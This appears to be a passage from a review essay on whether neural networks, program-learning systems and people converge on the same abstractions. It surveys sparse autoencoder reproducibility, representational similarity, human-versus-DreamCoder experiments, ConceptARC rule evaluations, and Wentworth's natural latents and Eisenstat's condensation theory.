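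Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds. They matched the features of two autoencoders one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest overall similarity. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for rebuilding the activation. They counted a matched pair as shared if the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both directions, where 1 means identical. The proportion shared was 42% for autoencoders with about 32,000 features trained on a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30% for those with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

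Random directions would match far less often, because the similarity between two of them in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space is almost always below 0.1. So the dictionaries converged to some extent, but most of their features still depended on the seed. Even across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in another dictionary responded to fragments of words.

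The overlap also depended on the method. It was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. An older type of autoencoder was more stable, and earlier studies that used it with smaller dictionaries had found over 90% overlap. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that similar behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

One-to-one matching may understate what two dictionaries have in common. A large dictionary often replaces one general feature with several specific ones, and a short sum of those might recover the original. Testing this would take a measure like the two-way comparison of savings for libraries. Paulo and Belrose's paired dictionaries describe the same network, so the differences between them show that a single model's activations don't determine one list of parts, at least with these methods. They don't show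 that two language models have different concepts.

### Similar geometry

In 2024, MIT researchers proposed a much more optimistic view of convergence. Their platonic representation hypothesis holds that, as networks become more capable, they converge on a common representation of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. The natural abstraction hypothesis similarly predicts that many kinds of learner will find the same abstractions. A network represents each input as a point in space, and the researchers based their evidence on comparisons of how different networks arranged the same inputs.

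*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports two problems with the usual comparisons. First, scores from measures that use the whole arrangement tend to rise with the number of dimensions, even for unrelated networks. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two networks with 40 layers each, that gives 1,600 chances to find a high score by luck. Larger networks usually have more dimensions and more layers, so they can look more alike without having learned more in common.

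Their correction works like the chance baseline for libraries. They shuffled the data so that each picture was paired with the wrong caption, then repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. They did this many times to find a threshold τ that unrelated arrangements would exceed only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is (score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ), or zero if the original score is below τ.

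Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. On a standard global measure of similarity, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation stayed near 0.85 on a local measure, which takes the ten nearest neighbours of each item in each model and counts how many are the same (about 1% for unrelated models). As the language models became more capable, their nearest neighbours increasingly matched those in the vision models, but the distances between items did not.

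Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Gröger says models can still differ significantly in how they represent the world globally. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) orders the possible kinds of agreement from loose to strict. It places the platonic claim at the strict end, but the evidence for that claim, the overlap between neighbours, is near the loose end.

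Even the local agreement has several possible causes. Two of the five families of vision models were versions of CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with captions, so they weren't independent of human language. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) says some of the alignment may reflect spurious correlations, and suggests studying how representations are used in tasks.

Even perfect geometric agreement would not show that two networks have the same discrete parts. Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries describe the same activations, so the geometry is identical by definition, yet most of the features for Llama don't match.

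For example, suppose a network places four objects at the corners of a square: large red, large blue, small red and small blue. One dictionary could have the features "large", "small", "red" and "blue", and describe each object with two of them. Another could have one feature for each combination, and describe each object with one. Both reproduce the square exactly, but they have no features in common. With ten sizes and ten colours, the first kind of dictionary would need 20 features and the second would need 100. A learner penalized for every entry in its dictionary would tend to learn the first kind, while one penalized only for the features it uses to describe each object would learn the second.

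## Whether people and machines form the same abstractions

Agreement is most informative when the learners are very different, as people and program learners are. Several experiments have given both the same tasks, but most compare something easier to measure than the abstractions themselves, such as description length or the order of pen strokes.

### Short descriptions and short programs

Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, looked for the boards that people find natural among the 65,536 possible four-by-four boards whose squares are each red or white. They covered one square of a board and asked a volunteer what colour it should be if a very simple rule had produced the board. The next volunteer received the completed board with a different square covered, and so on. Boards that came up often in this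 chain are ones that people expect, so the researchers kept the 500 most frequent.

Other volunteers then described the boards in enough detail for someone to reproduce them, giving 9 to 12 descriptions of each board. DreamCoder wrote programs that draw the same boards by moving a pen, once with library learning and once without it. With library learning, boards that people described more briefly tended to have shorter programs. Without it, the correlation was not significant. If the library made no difference, a gap at least this large between the two correlations would arise by chance about once in 300 such experiments (p = 0.0034).

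Matching lengths don't prove matching concepts, because two learners can find the same board simple for different reasons. If the left half of a board is red, three people might call it "the left half", "two columns", and "all red except a white block on the right", which are all short but use different abstractions. The best direct match is a board that people described as a "U shape", for which DreamCoder's program called a library function that draws a U.

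Kumar and colleagues also compared how similar the boards were to each other, based on people's descriptions and on DreamCoder. The similarities from people's descriptions were closer to those from library programs than to those from literal lists of red squares. But this analysis used only three boards, so it had only three pairs to compare.

Another experiment tested whether the descriptions and the library programs contain some of the same information. The researchers trained neural networks to play a game in which the player tries to uncover the red squares of a hidden board and avoid the white ones. People play better on boards from the human chain than on boards with similar statistics that a neural network generated. A network trained only on the game played better on the generated boards, even though it had practised on the human ones.

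Some networks then also had to predict, as they played, a numerical summary of either a human description or a DreamCoder program. Networks that predicted human descriptions became better at the human boards than at the others, as people are. So did networks that predicted library programs. Predicting literal lists of squares did not have this effect, and predicting programs written without a library gave no significant advantage on the human boards. The summaries of programs came from the network that guides DreamCoder's search, so the experiment can't show which library functions mattered. The boards had also been selected using people's expectations, so DreamCoder's material suited human concepts from the start.

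### Saving pieces for later

The pattern puzzles of Hernandez Cano and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because volunteers saved their own helpers. The two experiments, each with 30 people, used different sequences of patterns.

In the first experiment, most of the 14 patterns built on earlier ones. For example, the second pattern was the first with a square frame added, and the third was the second with black and white swapped. In the other experiment, the 16 patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden part. If the hidden part is a diagonal cross and the other shape is a square frame, the four patterns are the cross plus the frame, the cross minus the frame, the overlap of the two, and the frame added to a colour-swapped cross. The designers made sure that no pattern in a group offered a shortcut to another, so saving finished patterns helped little, while saving the hidden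 part made all four puzzles easier.

The researchers compared people with a model that saves whatever best compresses its solutions so far. Such a model has trouble with the groups of four. After the first pattern in a group, the hidden part and the whole solution have each occurred once, so a score that multiplies size by number of uses ranks the whole solution first because it is larger. By the time the hidden part has appeared in enough solutions to rank first, most of the group is over. A learner that expects the hidden part to recur can save it after the first pattern.

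Hernandez Cano and colleagues measured how much each set of helpers would compress the solutions to the full sequence of puzzles, including those still to come. In the first experiment, people and the compression model both came close to the best compression possible with hindsight. In the second, people stayed close to that limit, but the compression model fell behind. GPT-5.2, which wrote Python functions for the same puzzles, did worse than people in both experiments. It ran at a low reasoning setting, so its results don't show the best that language models could do.

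The researchers conclude that people choose helpers with future tasks in mind, but they did not build a model that predicts those tasks, so their conclusion depends on the failure of the alternatives they tried. A person might save the hidden part just because it looks like a natural piece. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to represent this kind of preference for regular shapes, and its helpers partly overlapped with people's, but its preferences may not match human ones well.

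The human library in these comparisons was a pool of popular helpers, which may be better than most people's own libraries because pooling removes individual mistakes. The researchers pooled GPT-5.2's helpers in the same way, but the compression model always produces the same library, so they compared many people's pooled helpers with the library of a single learner.

In the first sequence of patterns in *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* (Zhao, Sansone and colleagues, 2026), 53–64% of the people who made helpers on each of the first seven puzzles saved the most popular one. On four of the later puzzles, 81–94% did. The chance that two of these people, picked at random, both saved the most popular helper was therefore roughly a third on the first seven puzzles and 66–88% on those four later ones.

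Much of this agreement came from people saving the finished pattern, which was the same for everyone. In the last seven puzzles, 78.5% of those who made helpers saved it, far more than the third expected if each person had saved one step at random from a typical three-step solution. But people mainly shared the habit of saving the answer, which the researchers had chosen.

### Learning to draw

A stronger test is to give people and machines two different sets of tasks and see whether the difference changes them in the same way. *Learning abstract structure for drawing by efficient motor program induction* (Tian, Kryven and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test, in which about 100 people copied letters from an invented alien alphabet on touchscreens. Each letter had a few vertical lines with smaller shapes on them. The shapes were stacked along the vertical lines for one group and formed horizontal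 objects, such as dumbbells, for the other. Both groups then copied the same 18 ambiguous figures.

Some people in the first group drew a vertical line and then everything on it before starting the next line. Nobody in the second group did. The researchers then repeated the experiment with new volunteers and rotated test figures. People who had trained on the stacked shapes now preferred to move horizontally, so they had learned something about the structure of the figures, not just a habit of moving up and down.

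A system based on DreamCoder learned from the same two sets of pictures. It learned some drawing routines from both sets and others from only one. The version trained on the same pictures as a group of people matched that group's stroke order better than the other version did. This is good evidence that the tasks shaped what both people and the machine learned, because people were assigned to the groups at random and both versions of the system started with the same primitives.

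The match was only partial. The system predicted people's strokes better when it also preferred movements that are easy for the hand. The researchers estimated these preferences from people's drawings but averaged them over both groups, so the preferences can't explain the difference between the groups. Even with them, the system resembled people less than people in the same group resembled each other. Stroke order is also indirect evidence, since different routines can produce the same order.

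### The size of the pieces

People might also agree with machines about how large a reusable piece should be. Wong, McCarthy and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying concept libraries from language about object structure*, asked 465 people to write instructions for drawing or building objects such as vehicles, furniture and castles. The 2,000 objects were divided into eight categories of 250, and each came with a program that draws it.

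For each category, the researchers wrote four libraries, each containing the one before. For nuts and bolts, the smallest library has only basic shapes, such as lines and circles. The next adds polygons, the third adds rings of shapes, and the largest adds functions for almost complete objects. A simple translation model then learned which words tend to go with which functions. The better a library matches the way people divide up the objects, the better its programs should predict the words people used for new objects.

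The middle libraries, which have functions for parts such as wheels and windows, gave the best predictions in most categories. Wong and colleagues also add the number of concepts in each library to the average length of a program, and this sum was usually lowest for the middle libraries.

This measure penalizes large libraries much more than the description length that DreamCoder minimizes, because it averages program lengths instead of adding them. A new concept lowers it only if the concept saves more than one symbol per object on average, or 250 symbols over a whole category. With description length, a concept whose definition takes ten symbols only has to save more than ten in total. A learner that minimized description length might therefore prefer larger pieces than the ones people name.

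The study also can't show that a machine would find the middle library by itself, because the researchers built all four libraries from the functions that had generated the objects. Babble's nuts and bolts came from this collection, so Cao and colleagues were right to suspect that hand-designed functions had generated them. The people who designed the vehicles already thought of them as having wheels and windows, and the volunteers then used the same concepts to describe them.

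*Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions* (McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) studied how people develop abstractions together. The study had 49 pairs of people. In each of 12 rounds, one person saw two block towers, drawn from a set of three, and typed instructions for the other person, who tried to build them. At first, most instructions were about individual blocks. Later, people increasingly referred to whole towers, with phrases such as "C shape", and they used about 11 fewer words with each repetition.

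The pairs therefore moved towards the same unit, a whole tower, but they didn't settle on the same names for it. The vocabularies of different pairs were less alike at the end than at the beginning, so comparing words alone would suggest that the pairs had grown apart.

McCarthy and colleagues also simulated the task with a library learner. It learned functions for whole towers, but only after learning smaller chunks, such as a corner that two of the towers share. People rarely mentioned such chunks. They may not have formed them, or may have seen no reason to name them, so their messages may not show every abstraction they formed. In *PACE* (2024), artificial agents that worked together on building tasks also added shared abstractions for a while and then stopped. Each new abstraction shortens some messages, but both agents have to learn it.

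### Agreement between groups of people

Separate societies often have similar categories for things like colours and plants, which is surprising given how much individuals differ. *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations* (Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola, 2021) tested whether group size could explain this. The experiment used a series of 1,500 abstract shapes, each slightly different from the last, with no natural boundaries between them. In each round, one player typed a label of up to six characters for one of three shapes, and another player guessed which shape it was. Some people always played with the same partner, while others kept changing partners within groups of up to 50.

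On average, two separate pairs ended up with only 6% of their combined labels in common. Two groups of 50 had 50% in common and also divided the series of shapes in similar places.

The explanation is partly statistical. Suppose 30% of people would call a shape a "crab", and everyone else would choose one of many rare labels. In about half of all pairs, neither person would think of "crab". In a group of 50, about 15 people would, while hardly any rare label would be chosen by more than one or two. Players in the large group would keep encountering "crab" until most of them adopted it, and the same would happen in other large groups.

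Guilbeault and colleagues then showed that a group can also converge on an unpopular label. They planted people in six groups of 24, with instructions to use rare labels, such as "sumo" for the shapes that others usually called "crab". The planted people made up 37% of each group, and every group adopted their labels. The groups' vocabularies overlapped by 58%, compared with 35% for groups of the same size without planted people. Strong agreement between groups is therefore weak evidence that the shapes themselves lead people to a particular label. All the participants also lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language, so even separate groups shared a stock of words.

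Group size also affects how closely pooled libraries match. Two libraries, each made of the helpers most popular among 30 people, could match closely even if two individuals' libraries usually don't.

Real languages have had much longer to settle on their categories, and they still differ. Kemp and Regier (2012), in *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles*, found that the world's systems of words for relatives are close to the best possible trade-off between being simple and being informative. Many different systems achieve this. English has one word for a grandmother, while Swedish has separate words for a mother's mother and a father's mother:

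```
English:
grandmother(X,Z) :- mother(X,Y), parent(Y,Z).

Swedish:
mormor(X,Z) :- mother(X,Y), mother(Y,Z).
farmor(X,Z) :- mother(X,Y), father(Y,Z).
```

English has fewer words to learn, but each Swedish word gives more information. The Swedish words are enough to define the English one, since a grandmother is a `mormor` or a `farmor`, but "grandmother" alone isn't enough to define either Swedish word.

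*On the Optimality of Discrete Object Naming* (2025) notes that researchers have found similar signs of efficiency in names for colours and everyday objects. A pressure to be efficient rules out most systems but still leaves many. Which of these a learner ends up with depends on how much weight it gives to simplicity, similar to the weight DreamCoder's designers put on library size. Languages are also not fully independent cases. Levinson (2012), in a commentary on the kinship study, points out that social uses and descent from earlier cultures also shape systems of kinship terms.

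### Whether models use the intended rule

Language models can now solve many puzzles designed around human concepts, but a correct answer doesn't show that a model used the concept. ConceptARC is a set of ARC-style puzzles organized around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle has a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a change, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid.

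Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three models for the rule as well as the finished grid, then judged whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties using the numbers that stood for their colours, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the rarest colours and take the one with the second-lowest number, which happened to give the right answer.

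The models received the grids as numbers, while the people, from an earlier study, saw pictures:

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |

So o3 was slightly more accurate than people but much more likely to get the right answer with some other rule. People's rules also mentioned objects and shapes more often, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and numbers.

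Part of the gap may come from the form of the puzzles, since a person who saw only a table of numbers might also notice patterns in the numbers. When the models received pictures, they completed far fewer grids correctly but often still understood the puzzle. For example, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. The human figure is also uncertain, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids. If all of those were unintended or wrong, which is unlikely but possible, the human total would be about 26%, almost the same as for o3.

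Each model's rules also varied between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids, the rule fell into the same category (intended, unintended or wrong) all three times in only 54–56% of cases. Some of this variation probably comes from the judging, since two judges gave the same rule the same label only about 85% of the time.

All three models date from 2025. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, but only models with publicly available weights and not the strongest of 2026. It used 1,600 newly generated puzzles for the same 16 concepts, each with ten test grids instead of the usual three. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

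If the model had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. It therefore seems to have found a reliable rule for a fair number of puzzles. In many others, it either had a rule that works for only some grids or made mistakes applying the right one. Mondorf and colleagues didn't ask the model for its rules, so their results can't distinguish between the two.

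They instead recorded each model's activations after it had read a puzzle's examples. They then checked how often these activations were closer to those for a puzzle of the same kind than to those for a puzzle of a different kind, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. In the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where the effect was strongest, the figure was 73% for puzzles that use the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 65% for puzzles that share one of the 16 concepts. The model seems to group puzzles more by what happens to the objects than by the concepts that people used to organize them.

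People might do the same. A human annotator who had the list of concepts picked the intended one for 97% of the puzzles, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to sort the puzzles without the list. About half of the 16 concepts are themselves operations, such as completing a shape, so the two ways of grouping overlap.

Shared training data can't fully explain the grouping by operation. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network called VARC from scratch on the puzzles alone, so it had never seen any human writing. Its figures were even higher, at 86% for operations and 71% for concepts. But the researchers had generated every puzzle by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an operation, each a function in a language they designed. VARC may have grouped the puzzles by operation because it was recovering the functions that produced them.

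## Theories of why concepts would be shared

Two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. Suppose Alice and Bob each model the flips of a bent coin. Alice assumes that the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads, and she starts by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Bob imagines an urn that starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". In his model, each flip is a random draw from the urn, after which the ball goes back in along with another of the same kind. After h heads and t tails, both models give the next flip the same probability of heads:

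(h + 1) ÷ (h + t + 2)

Alice's and Bob's models assign the same probability to every possible sequence of flips, so no amount of flipping could show which is right. But Alice's model contains a fixed hidden number, while Bob's contains an urn whose contents change after every flip.

Two models can make the same predictions with different internal parts. Quine discussed this kind of problem in "On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World" (1975), and *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from it. A theory of shared concepts must therefore explain why learners would choose the same parts, or show that one learner's parts can be translated into the other's. Program learners face the same problem. For example, Bonet and Geffner's two strange Blocksworld predicates predict the same moves as the usual three.

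### Three possible answers

The most ambitious answer is the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* starts from the idea that only a little of the information in one part of the world matters far away. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict most of its effects from a few quantities, such as its temperature and volume. According to *Natural Abstraction*, the hypothesis has two parts: the world has short summaries of this kind, which are the concepts people typically use, and a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones. The first part could be true without the second, because a learner might never need some of the available summaries.

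The more modest convergent abstraction hypothesis, from May 2026, holds that learners form similar concepts when they have similar data and face similar pressures, such as a need to save memory. By analogy, sharks and dolphins separately evolved similar shapes because both swim fast. But both also have backbones, and squid, which hunt in the same water but have no backbone, are shaped very differently. Likewise, learners might no longer form similar concepts if their design, goals or training changed.

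A third possibility is that several vocabularies are equally good, and the choice between them is a matter of accident or convention. Each of the three answers could be right about different concepts. For instance, any creature that moves around probably needs a concept of distance, but there is no natural reason to measure it in metres rather than feet.

The answers lead to different predictions about a given concept. If the concept is natural, learners should agree on it even when they have little else in common. If it is only convergent, agreement should weaken as the learners become less alike. If it is one of several equally good options, even learners that differ only in their random seeds may disagree, although each learner's vocabulary might be definable in terms of the other's.

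### Natural latents

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two modelers, Alice and Bob, and ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whatever model he uses.

To see how their answer works, suppose a dealer tosses a fair coin to choose a colour, red or black. The dealer then turns over one card from each of two shuffled packs that contain only that colour. Call the suits of the two cards X₁ and X₂. The colour, Λ, is a *natural latent* because it meets two conditions:

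- **Mediation:** once you know the latent, the observations are independent.<br>P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)
- **Redundancy:** each observation is enough to work out the latent.<br>Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

If you know the colour is red, you learn nothing more about the second card by seeing a heart from the first pack. You can also see the colour from either card alone.

Suppose Alice's latent is the colour and Bob has some other latent. His model makes the same predictions about the two cards, and his latent also makes them independent. If Bob could know the value of his latent and still be unsure of the colour, each card could still be red or black. Since the cards are independent given his latent, they would sometimes have different colours. But they never do, so Bob's latent must determine the colour.

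Bob's latent might contain other information, such as the time of day, in which case Alice couldn't fully determine his latent from hers. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the first card as his latent, because once he knows that card, the second adds no information about it. Alice's latent must then be recoverable from the first card alone. Bob could also use the second card, so her latent must be recoverable from that card alone too.

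### How precise the translation is

With real data, the conditions usually hold only approximately. Suppose that Alice and Bob see 1,000 flips of the bent coin and treat the two halves as their observations. The halves are independent given the bias, so Alice's latent meets the mediation condition exactly. It meets the redundancy condition only roughly. For a coin that is close to fair, the proportion of heads in 500 flips has a standard error of

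√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.022

Each half therefore fixes the bias to within about 4.5 percentage points, 95% of the time.

Bob can use the contents of his urn after 500 flips. Given these contents, the two halves of the flips are also independent in his model, because the first half affects the second only through them. If the first half had 300 heads, the urn has 301 "heads" balls out of 502. Bob can translate "this coin lands heads about 60% of the time" into "about 60% of the balls are marked heads after 500 flips". But he can't work out the bias to ten decimal places, because 500 flips don't contain that information.

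A coarser concept can be easier to recover. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 coin flips and ask whether heads or tails was more common in the first. Someone who sees only the second batch is left with 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins within about three percentage points of fair, which make up roughly 6% of the possibilities. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

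The majority is still not a natural latent, because it doesn't make the batches independent. After 900 heads in the first batch, you should expect more heads in the second than after 600, although heads has the majority in both cases. Alice therefore has to balance the two conditions, because a very precise latent is hard to recover from each part and a very coarse one leaves some of the connection between the parts unexplained.

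Some sets of observations have no useful natural latent. An exact one exists only if the observations become independent once you know something that each of them reveals. Under a looser definition, each observation doesn't have to reveal the latent, but must tell you as much about it as all the observations together. An update to the online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in the original proof that a latent of the looser kind always implies an approximate one of the stricter kind. A new proof was published in August 2026. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* says the result is useful because the looser kind is relatively easy to find in data, by looking for three variables such that knowing any one makes the other two independent.

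### Condensation

A model of the world needs many latent variables, and each may be relevant to different observations. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) studies collections of these variables. It labels each one with the observations it helps to explain, then measures how much information a learner has to look up to answer questions about any subset of the observations.

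For a subset Q, the score is

score(Q) = sum of H(Λ<sub>S</sub> | latents above Λ<sub>S</sub>), for every label S that overlaps Q

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record something. The latents "above" Λ<sub>S</sub> are those whose labels contain all of S and at least one more observation. The learner must be able to reconstruct each observation from the latents labelled with it, so the score cannot be lower than the entropy of the observations in Q. If it equals this minimum for every subset, the condensation is perfect.

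Add a third pack to the card example. Each suit takes two bits to record, one for the colour and one for the choice between the two suits of that colour. There are three obvious ways to store the information:

| Way of storing the suits | Bits for one card | Bits for two cards | Bits for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each suit separately | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one latent | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A shared latent for colour, plus one bit per card | 2 | 3 | 4 |
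| Lowest possible score | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A learner that minimised only total length would not prefer the shared colour to one large block, because both take four bits. Condensation favours the shared colour because it also makes the score as low as possible for one or two cards. *Condensation and relevance* contrasts mashing information together with sorting it into separate droplets, which lets a learner answer a typical question from a small part of its information.

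Eisenstat proves that for any two perfect condensations of the same observations, a latent in one, together with all the latents above it, determines the corresponding combination in the other, and vice versa. The individual latents can still differ. For each card, Alice might record "yes" if the suit is hearts or spades, while Bob records "yes" if it is hearts or clubs. Neither answer determines the other. If Alice records "yes", for example, Bob's answer is "yes" for a heart but "no" for a spade. But once they know the card's colour, each can work out the other's answer.

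Perfect scores aren't always possible. Suppose two lights are each on or off at random, and a third is on exactly when they differ. Any two lights determine the third, so all three together contain just two bits. But any two are independent of each other, so a shared latent would have nothing to record. A learner that stores each light separately uses three bits for all three instead of two. If it stores only the first two and reconstructs the third, it needs two bits instead of one to answer a question about the third. Nothing in the observations favours storing one pair over another.

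Eisenstat's more general theorem covers imperfect scores but gives a weaker guarantee. Information that one learner keeps in a single latent may be spread across neighbouring latents in the other learner's model. Alice may therefore need a larger group of Bob's latents to recover one of hers, and some uncertainty may remain. The limit on that uncertainty weakens as the scores get worse.

### How the two theories fit together

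Both theories concern which other concepts learners must share if they already agree on a few variables. A natural latent can be turned into a condensation by labelling it with every observation and storing each observation separately below it. An exact natural latent gives a perfect condensation, while for an approximate one, the errors in its two conditions add up. Eisenstat's agreement theorem then implies that two natural latents must determine each other.

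In the other direction, the observations are approximately independent given all the latents that a good condensation uses for more than one of them. You can recover these latents from the observations with any one left out, but not necessarily from a single observation. With three packs of cards, the only such latent is the colour, which any card reveals. If the first two packs also shared some information that the third lacked, the third card alone wouldn't be enough to recover all the shared latents.

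### From random variables to programs

These theorems have weaker implications for libraries than they first seem to, because they assume that the learners make the same predictions about the relevant observations. For example, "green" and "grue" are the same variable for past emeralds, and the theorems can't determine which will fit later ones.

The learners must also divide their observations in the same way. In a list task, the observations are already divided into separate examples. If the task is to keep the numbers greater than two, the examples are independent once you know the rule, and you can infer the rule from either half of a large enough set. The rule is therefore approximately a natural latent, which would explain why successful learners agree about what a list program should do.

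But the rule is a pattern of behaviour, and the theorem applies equally however that behaviour is computed. On lists of non-negative numbers, the outputs of EC2's and DreamCoder's `maximum` functions are the same random variable, even though only DreamCoder's version uses `filter`. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that a learner will invent `filter` in the course of learning `maximum`.

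It also doesn't account for the length of a translation. Suppose a latent has a million possible values, and Bob's model assigns an arbitrary code to each. His latent determines Alice's exactly, but he may need a table with a million entries to translate it. Two libraries that needed translations that long wouldn't be interdefinable.

Condensation is closer to library learning, because a latent that helps to explain several observations is like a function that several programs call. The doubling and subtracting programs make the comparison concrete. If we count symbols instead of bits, looking up one program means reading its code and any library function it uses:

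| Program needed | Symbols without `map` | Symbols with `map` |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 14 | 16 |
| Subtracting one | 13 | 16 |
| Both | 27 | 20 |

Adding `map` saves seven symbols when the learner needs both programs but takes two or three extra when it needs only one. Neither library is best for every question, so the theorem about perfect scores wouldn't apply even to this small example. Library learners usually minimize only the total in the last row, which allows more ties.

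Eisenstat's theory also has an algorithmic version, which uses strings instead of random variables. This version has trouble with biased coins, as *condensation and relevance* explains. Recording a single flip takes a whole bit even if the coin almost always lands heads, so knowing the bias doesn't shorten the record. Grouping many flips together avoids this, but then someone has to decide how to group them. The post suggests counting some symbols as shorter than others, but leaves the details open.

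*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) studies something more like a library, a model in which layers of hidden modules produce a written chain of reasoning. It proves that if two such models give every chain the same probability and both meet certain conditions, they have the same modules, apart from the names of each module's states. The proof identifies the hidden layer closest to the text, treats it as observed, and repeats the argument for the layer above.

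One of its conditions is that no two modules have exactly the same connections to the layers around them. Otherwise, the text might not show whether there were two modules or one combined module. Another is that the text reveals the state of each module in the lowest hidden layer. Real libraries could easily break such conditions. LibT5's maze library, for example, had many functions that did nearly the same thing.

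Varied data can help separate concepts that would otherwise look alike. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) shows that hidden concepts can be identified if the classes in the data are diverse enough, and that some can be identified even when this condition doesn't hold for all of them. SIFT likewise needed more informative data for Grid than for most other planning domains.

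### Which answer fits the experiments

Wentworth and Lorell believe convergence is largely the default in practice. They point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests the babies already have the concept or something close to it. They also cite recognisable features inside neural networks, and evidence that separate networks have similar representations. But babies have similar brains and surroundings, and most of the networks learned from human data, so these examples fit the convergent abstraction hypothesis at least as well. Wentworth and Lorell's claim about networks also relies on the platonic representation hypothesis, and Gröger and colleagues' corrections weaken some of the evidence for that hypothesis.

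Very different learners arriving at the same abstractions would be good evidence for natural abstractions. The closest cases are AM's match with Ramanujan and the matching predicates for Gripper, but AM used mathematicians' heuristics and both planning methods used STRIPS. Nobody has yet shown that learners with unrelated starting languages build the same library from tasks that people didn't design.

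The convergent abstraction hypothesis has better support, because in several experiments changing one feature of a learner also changed its concepts. AM never found numbers after Lenat removed its concept of equality. People and a DreamCoder-based system shifted their drawing habits in the same direction when trained on the same alien letters. The choice of inputs probably also explains much of MASS's shift towards the Lagrangian.

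Other results favour the view that several vocabularies are equally good. Any one of Tannen and colleagues' six set operations can define the others, and in He and colleagues' simplified networks, each neuron is equally likely to settle on any frequency. The sparse autoencoders are harder to interpret. They differed only in their seeds, so even under the convergent abstraction hypothesis we would expect more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found. The hypothesis could still be right if short combinations of one dictionary's features can define another's, or if training was too short or too weak to find the best features.

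### Objections and replies

Some critics argue that almost all agreement comes from similarities between the learners, not from the world. A learner with a black-and-white camera won't develop a concept of blue, and one with unlimited memory may not need to summarize anything. The concepts a learner needs also depend on its goals. In a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares, a player who scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white needs the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". A player who scores points for a white border and a black four-by-four centre needs "border" and "centre" instead.

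One reply is that a narrow learner needs only some of the natural abstractions, while learners with broader abilities will need nearly all of them. If both players shared a board, for example, each would have to predict the other and would benefit from learning the other's concepts. Deafblind people also learn most of the concepts that others have, despite very different sensory input.

The game is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because the squares start with random colours. Knowing one square's colour doesn't help predict another's, so the board has no natural latent to discover. The players' concepts come entirely from the scoring rules. The game shows that learners can have useful concepts that aren't natural in Wentworth's sense, but it doesn't show that they would miss a natural one if it existed.

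Other critics question the favourite example, a gas. In statistical mechanics, a system's entropy depends on how you group its microscopic states, and the laws of motion don't dictate a grouping. The microscopic basis of temperature also varies. In a simple gas it reflects the motion of molecules, but radiation, which contains no molecules, also has a temperature. More broadly, physicists use different theories at different scales, and AI systems learn from data recorded with human instruments, mostly at human scales.

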